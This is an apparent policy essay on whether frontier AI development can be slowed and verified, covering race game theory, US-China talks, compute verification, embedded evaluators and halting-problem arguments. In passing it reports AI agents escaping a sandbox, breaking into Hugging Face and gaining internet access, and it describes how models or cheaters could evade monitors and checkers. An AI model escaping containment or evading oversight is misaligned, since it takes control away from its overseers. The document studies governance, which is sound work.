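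Some critics add that restrictions hinder these defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on controlling models may draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that restricting open models could leave defenders less prepared. Hugging Face, for example, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped agents broke in.

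Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a chokepoint can fail suddenly, and a single failure is enough to let a model's weights spread. This is a reason not to rely on non-proliferation alone, but a policy that only delays the spread of a dangerous ability can still succeed, because the delay gives people time to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want. AISI makes this case for cybersecurity, where defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have comparable models. Pilz and colleagues likewise recommend that leading developers warn governments about dangerous abilities before others can reproduce them.

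Resilience can also be too slow. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Large software companies can shorten that gap, but a hospital with old equipment and a small IT department may be unable to. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If governments don't invest, the two expect them to fall back on extraordinary measures such as non-proliferation, which they consider more onerous and less effective.

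Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Barnett largely about how bad the worst outcomes could be. They expect AI to develop like earlier technologies, gradually enough for institutions to adapt. Barnett worries about models that could kill very large numbers of people or automate the research that leads to such models. No society could rely on recovering from a catastrophe on that scale. If he is right about the danger, even an unreliable attempt to keep these models from spreading may be justified.

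Biology is the hardest case for both sides. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A lead of a few months is enough to fix many software flaws, but it leaves very little time to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. Governments would need to prepare defences against engineered pathogens years in advance, and to intervene before anyone published the weights of a model that could help make one.

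## Does rivalry between companies and states rule out restraint?

A government that blocks a dangerous model also holds back its own developers, and many people object that rivals will carry on. If one American company pauses, they argue, another will overtake it, and if the US government makes all its companies pause, Chinese companies will overtake them. On this view, restraint would give away the lead without making anyone safer, because somebody less careful would build the same system a little later.

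On this argument, developers may race even if no one is reckless. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but still race because it can't control the others.

### The race as a game

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Higher numbers are better for the developer concerned.

| | B restrains | B races |
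|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had restrained.

Now suppose that a developer who races alone can expect a penalty, which cuts its payoff from 5 to 3. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint gives A an average of 4p, while racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better if

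4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

A developer who sees an 80% chance that its rival will hold back should therefore hold back too, while one who puts the chance at 50% should race. If both expect a race, both will race, and each will see its pessimism confirmed. People who keep repeating that rivals will never stop can help cause such a race. Without the penalty, these beliefs make no difference, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not.

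Other changes can make restraint easier. A heavier penalty that cut the lone racer's payoff to 2 would lower the required probability from two thirds to one half. Early warning of cheating would lower it by the same amount if it raised the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1. This is one reason it matters whether anyone can check compliance.

Repetition can sustain restraint even without a penalty. Suppose the developers face the same choice every year, and each would respond to a betrayal by racing forever. Restraint is then in each developer's interest if it values a gain next year at least a third as much as the same gain today. But this threat is useless if a short lead in AI becomes permanent, because the betrayed developer could never catch up.

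These payoffs are invented, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI would choose different ones. Someone who expects a two-sided race to end in catastrophe might rate it at −5. Restraining alone, which is rated 0, would then be better than racing against a rival. Someone who expects AI to develop like earlier technologies might see little benefit in mutual restraint.

### Trading safety for speed

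*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus s is highest finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

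Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must cut its own to just below s − Δ to overtake, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader sets s to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the risk falls to 50%.

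Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams can also increase the danger, and that teams often take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The second finding is a problem for proposals to make AI development more transparent. However, the teams in the model can't make agreements, so it doesn't show what would happen if they learned that a rival was keeping one. The model also assumes that a single winner takes everything and that nobody punishes carelessness. It shows how dangerous an ungoverned race could be, but not whether anyone could govern it.

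Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, doubts that the United States and China are in an AI race. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence for many Americans' claim that the Chinese government was racing towards superintelligence.

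If he is right, the payoffs in the table may not describe China's position. Since then Chinese companies have released models close to the frontier. This shows they compete with American companies, but it doesn't establish that their government wants to reach superintelligence first. The government could still change its aims if it believed the United States was about to reach it.

### Developers ask for a way to slow down

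In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help to build their successors. It said that slowing the technology would probably be good if it were possible, but that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists five obstacles to this. Anthropic had acknowledged all but the last:

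- There is too little time, because earlier arms control regimes took decades to build.
- AI is harder to control than earlier weapons. Developers can hide training runs more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead.
- Verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world.
- Nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of chips.
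- China is unlikely to take part.

The need to control chips is also an opportunity, because governments already restrict chip sales. Goldstein says Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken the American lead. He still prefers a collective effort against "steep odds" to doing nothing, so he does not treat the obstacles as proof that restraint is impossible.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 of them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of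 the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. The statement shows that people with influence over the leading companies say they would welcome a common way to slow down. But signing it required little of them, so it is weak evidence that they would accept strict limits.

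Competition between American companies is a reason to regulate them, because they are all subject to a government that can penalise any company that races ahead. That government had already held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. The United States and China have no government above them, so the argument that rivalry rules out restraint is much stronger for states than for companies.

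### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

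1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. That goes further than a statement of support, though outside evaluators alone don't slow a company down. Some forms of the second step would need government help because they are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". Competition law, for example, generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit output.

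Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks if developers used it to make their models safer. He also thinks a coordinated approach could provide this time without giving up the American lead. But the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind in early 2026, so American companies could not stop completely for a year and expect to stay ahead.

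The leaders could perhaps slow down for longer than four months, since followers learn partly from their models. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead. Qi (2026) writes in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, that Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese companies that allegedly train on American models' outputs. A larger lead would let American companies take more care, as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, but the controls could also increase enmity.

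Qi reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds competing models, expressed similar views. Altman had already said in July that OpenAI might have to slow down so that society could prepare for more capable models. Three competitors had now publicly supported slowing down, but none had said by how much or for how long.

### Pauses by one company

OpenAI has stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. Axios reported Altman as saying that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause model training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's own account, describes another pause from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of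 them gained limited access to the internet.

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These decisions contradict the claim that no company can stop alone and remain competitive. OpenAI evidently did so after an 11-day pause. But it was responding to its own failures, which could have led to lawsuits and new regulation, and it decided for itself when to resume. A year-long pause would set a company back much further. OpenAI's willingness to accept a short pause is weak evidence that all the leading companies would accept a long one, even together.

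### "China will not stop"

American politicians rejected a slowdown mainly because of China. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report that Qi cites. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

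Johnson's objection applies to an American moratorium that China does not join. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and the objection doesn't show that China would refuse a mutual agreement. Trump's opposition is strong evidence that the United States will not accept global limits while he is president, but it does little to show that the country could not comply with them.

Chinese commentators were just as suspicious of American motives. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, told Qi that American companies wanted to slow China down because its models were improving quickly. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

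Goldstein suspects China of much the same trick. If each side thinks the other's offer of restraint is a ruse, each will put the probability of restraint well below the two thirds that the game requires, even if neither prefers a race.

Chinese officials did not reject cooperation. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to the slowdown debate by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development. He left room for talks but did not offer to limit training. The experts Qi interviewed were speaking to a state-owned newspaper, so their comments may reflect the official message more than what Chinese negotiators would accept.

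### A dialogue and a hotline

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told him that such talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to talk even for people who expect no agreement.

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi visited Washington, and the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought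 the smaller steps were worthwhile.

The governments planned another round of the dialogue for November. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators should define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

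It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month.

Accounts of what the leaders agreed also differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no such agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

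Bessent described a narrower promise, in which the leaders agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would limit how the two countries use AI, but it would not slow the development of more capable models. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

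The incident channel also falls short of restraint. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Abiri adds that it can help only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The channel does nothing to make racing less profitable. At best, honest reports of incidents could gradually give each government more reason to trust the other.

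The Cold War shows that one can infer little from a hotline about how soon rivals will agree to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

### A British proposal

Britain wants to bring more countries into the discussion. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

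The United States and China both belong to the G20, but the proposal commits neither to anything. Burnham made the proposal 11 days after Trump, in Shenzhen, rejected global regulation.

How far rivalry would obstruct the compact depends on the compact's terms. A developer that reports incidents or admits independent testers loses little time, so it can comply even if some rivals don't. A long halt to training would set it back much further. To make a halt acceptable, governments would need penalties large enough to deter the United States and China from continuing to train while others stopped, and Britain cannot impose those by itself.

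## Could anyone check that an agreement is being kept?

A penalty deters a government only if it thinks someone would catch it cheating. Many people doubt that anyone could, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a missile silo. From the outside, a data centre that is training a forbidden model looks much like one that is processing bank payments. On this view, each side would have to assume that the other was cheating, so no agreement to limit AI could last.

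The argument is stronger for some agreements than for others, because inspectors may need to establish any of the following:

- where AI chips are
- whether anyone is carrying out large training runs
- what people use finished models for
- whether researchers are still developing better methods

Inspectors can look for chips and large data centres because they are physical objects, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and notebooks.

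*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on such projects through six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

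### Finding the chips

Inspectors could start with a register of new AI chips as they leave the factory. Each chip would have an identity number, and the register would record its owners until it was destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors keep account of uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, judges that a register needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Even the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, 10,000, would be enough for a project of the kind Baker and colleagues consider.

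Satellites can detect large sites by their buildings, cooling equipment and heat, but they reveal less about what is inside. For example, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times the low end.

Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a coded challenge, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain security hardware that could support the system.

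### Looking inside a data centre

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Software can often recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody was trying to disguise what the chips were doing.

Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a country runs 1,000 large computing jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training runs. Software that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would flag nine or ten of the undeclared training runs, along with about 50 of the other jobs. Inspectors would need some other way to tell them apart.

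Inspectors could visit the sites, which requires no new technology. But visits take a lot of labour, and inspectors can't watch every site all the time. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to check a developer's own account of its work. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, with a record of the data it used. Inspectors would choose a few stretches of the training run at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether they got the same result. Power sensors would help show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing at the site.

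This approach would let a rival check the work without taking the model away. Baker and colleagues think data centres could add some of the necessary devices to their existing chips, but the methods have unsolved technical problems.

The most precise check would be a chip that securely counts its own operations. H100s already have counters, but their designers meant them for finding faults, and nobody has built a working prototype that is secure enough for a treaty. One estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the firms began now, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, governments lose the power to impose such designs by about 2032, as chipmaking spreads to more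 countries and developers need fewer large sites. In its optimistic scenario, they keep that power until about 2036.

The paper argues that a treaty could rely on such chips even if they were not tamper-proof, as long as tampering left evidence that inspectors could find.

### Asking the people involved

A large AI project needs many people, and any of them might report a violation. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would speak up is

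1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

But employees of a secret government project do not decide independently whether to report violations, because they may share the same loyalties and fear the same punishment. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but say it is unclear how effective they would be.

The table combines their assessment with the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

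| Means | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, heat and power data | Where large sites are | Usable now for rough estimates |
| On-site inspection | What equipment a site contains | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Usable now, with unclear effectiveness |
| Chip register | Who holds each new chip | Needs engineering |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs engineering |
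| Sensors, network monitors and repeated stretches of training | Whether declared work matches what the chips did | Needs research and trials |
| Chips that securely count operations | How large a training run was | Needs research, then years to replace older chips |

### Several imperfect checks

Several unreliable checks can catch most violations if inspectors can combine them. Suppose three independent checks each catch half of all violations. A violation then has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of escaping all three, so together they catch 87.5%.

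The checks catch fewer violators if they share a weakness. Suppose one trick defeats all three, and a fifth of violators know it. The checks catch 87.5% of the others, which is 70% of all violators. Even with more checks that had the same weakness, the share caught could never exceed 80%. Baker and colleagues therefore want layers that depend on different things, such as hardware and human witnesses.

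Extra checks also help only where a government might cheat. If three checks cover declared data centres but only one covers hidden sites, a government that wants to cheat will use a hidden site, where its chance of getting caught is 50%. Baker and colleagues therefore say that a verification system is only as robust as its weakest part.

Inspectors don't always have to prove what happened. Under nuclear non-proliferation rules, other states can treat a government's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An AI agreement could make such a refusal a violation in itself.

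### Missiles and germs

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side declared its missiles and let the other's inspectors count them, watch their destruction and return at short notice. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

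Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, and the Americans used X-ray equipment to tell them apart. Under START, a 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The two governments could check each other's weapons without revealing all their own secrets, and an AI agreement would require the same.

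Inspection did not guarantee lasting compliance. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. If each worker had a 1% chance of speaking up, independently of the others, someone would almost certainly have exposed the programme much sooner.

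Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said it would not catch violators and could expose military and commercial secrets.

Large training runs resemble missiles more than biological weapons, since they need conspicuous sites and parts that few factories make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, however, that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radioactivity but have no such way to detect chips. AI research is more like biology, because a small team can do forbidden work with the same equipment and skills it uses for permitted work.

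Inspectors may also have less time than they had with missiles. The American negotiator Paul Nitze argued that verification was good enough if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A site like Horinger could finish a very large training run in about five weeks, so an annual inspection could come far too late.

### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter system. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett, who rated the ways governments could lose control of AI, is one of them. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main rules would be:

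- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site.
- Nobody may do research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Several open-weight models have already exceeded this limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

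The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to check. At the efficiency assumed for Horinger, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The whole Horinger site could do it in less than nine hours, so inspectors would have to watch large sites continuously. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first. Fewer inspections would be needed once tamper-resistant monitoring hardware was available.

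Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that violators could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. The two positions are partly compatible, because constant access for inspectors can make up for immature hardware. But governments would then have to let a rival's inspectors into their most valuable data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

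The ban on research is the hardest part to verify. The coalition would use legal prohibitions and several kinds of monitoring, drawing on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons research. The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging precedent, although no inspectors were looking for it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have started to let outsiders examine their work from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Such tests could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, for example, because that problem arose during development.

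Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

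In an 11-week study, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal performance data, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, but outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning.

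METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it thought privately. In August the company said in a public report that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report said the true figure was plausibly above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

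OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and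 that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms governing what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

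A month before Anthropic's announcement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to the company to hold it to account, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. A law could fix the last problem, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now calls for legislation that provides for embedded evaluators.

These programmes are useful practice for verification, but they don't show that rival states could inspect each other's laboratories. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public because competitors might use it. The US government would have stronger reasons to keep such evidence from Chinese inspectors.

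### What could be checked, and when

The United States and China could already verify a limit on building very large data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes capping how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Governments would declare their sites, account for their chips and admit inspectors at short notice, as they do under the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Satellites could reveal a very large undeclared site. The cap would slow the growth of computing power, but it would not show how either country was using its existing data centres. Each government can also already check whether its own companies are following disclosure and testing rules, by demanding documents or placing evaluators in their offices.

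Rivals would find it harder to verify a cap on the size of training runs, or a rule that developers must test a model before deploying it widely. If governments want to rely mainly on secure chips, they will probably have to wait until the 2030s. They could start sooner with sensors and jointly trusted computers if trials went well, or with resident inspectors if they were willing to accept them.

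No known method would let one government verify that another has stopped small-scale research or deleted every copy of a model. Checking how another government uses its models is almost as difficult. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control the use of finished models. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Neither the US nor China can therefore verify with existing methods that the other is keeping the promise Trump and Xi reportedly made to keep humans involved in major military operations.

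## Do mathematical impossibility results show that AI cannot be governed?

Several writers cite mathematical impossibility theorems to argue that nobody can contain AI, verify it or make it fair. Limits on what inspectors can check may ease with time, but no amount of money or political will can overcome a theorem that applies. However, a theorem applies only when its assumptions hold, and it rules out a policy only if the policy needs exactly what the theorem proves impossible.

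### No program can check every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

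Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do, such as harming people, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They imagine a procedure that reports whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans. A program that carries out some calculation and then does something harmful causes harm only if the calculation stops. The procedure would therefore also reveal whether any given calculation stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that nobody can guarantee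 its containment. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also draws on Rice's theorem.

The proof shows that no single procedure judges every program correctly. A procedure could still be right about nearly all programs, or about the one program a regulator has to judge. Alfonseca and his co-authors acknowledge that people use their phones every day without a formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

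### A regulator can refuse

The theorem would make a regulator's job impossible if the job were to approve every harmless system and block every harmful one, but few regulators have that duty. A drug regulator, for example, can refuse a drug whose maker has not shown that it is safe, even if the drug is harmless.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines what a gatekeeper can still do when deciding whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. Each decision must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is that a program must never perform a certain action, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program, but there will be some safe programs that the gatekeeper cannot confirm are safe.

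One of his examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved when he wrote. The gatekeeper can refuse to run it. The Linux operating system takes this approach to small programs that extend its core, running only those that its verifier can prove safe.

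This policy also rejects safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested very simple lists of approved designs on miniature abstract machines. The lists never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines they admitted fell from 72% to 47% as the machines grew from three states to five. Frontier models are a much harder case, and nobody can currently prove that one is safe in general. A regulator who demanded such a proof would have to refuse them all. That might be a bad policy, but the theorem does not make it unworkable.

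Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could settle every question about them by running each program for long enough. This is little help in practice, because a program that uses only 300 bits of memory can be in more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about a program's first T steps must sometimes take about as long as running those steps. A gatekeeper may therefore do as well by running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. This is safe only if the program cannot escape the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in July.

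Hard cases are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% of them unsafe, and found that watching each for 128 steps exposed every violation he could identify. But programs written to defeat a particular checker fooled every checker that took a shortcut. The second result matters more for AI because a capable model might try to evade the people and programs checking it.

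### Forty years of imperfect antivirus software

People have long worked on computer security despite the same kind of theorem. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can precisely distinguish viruses from all other programs. His counterexample is a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other files only if the detector clears it. Cohen also pointed out that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that can evade it. He suggested tolerating false alarms and a few misses to catch many viruses.

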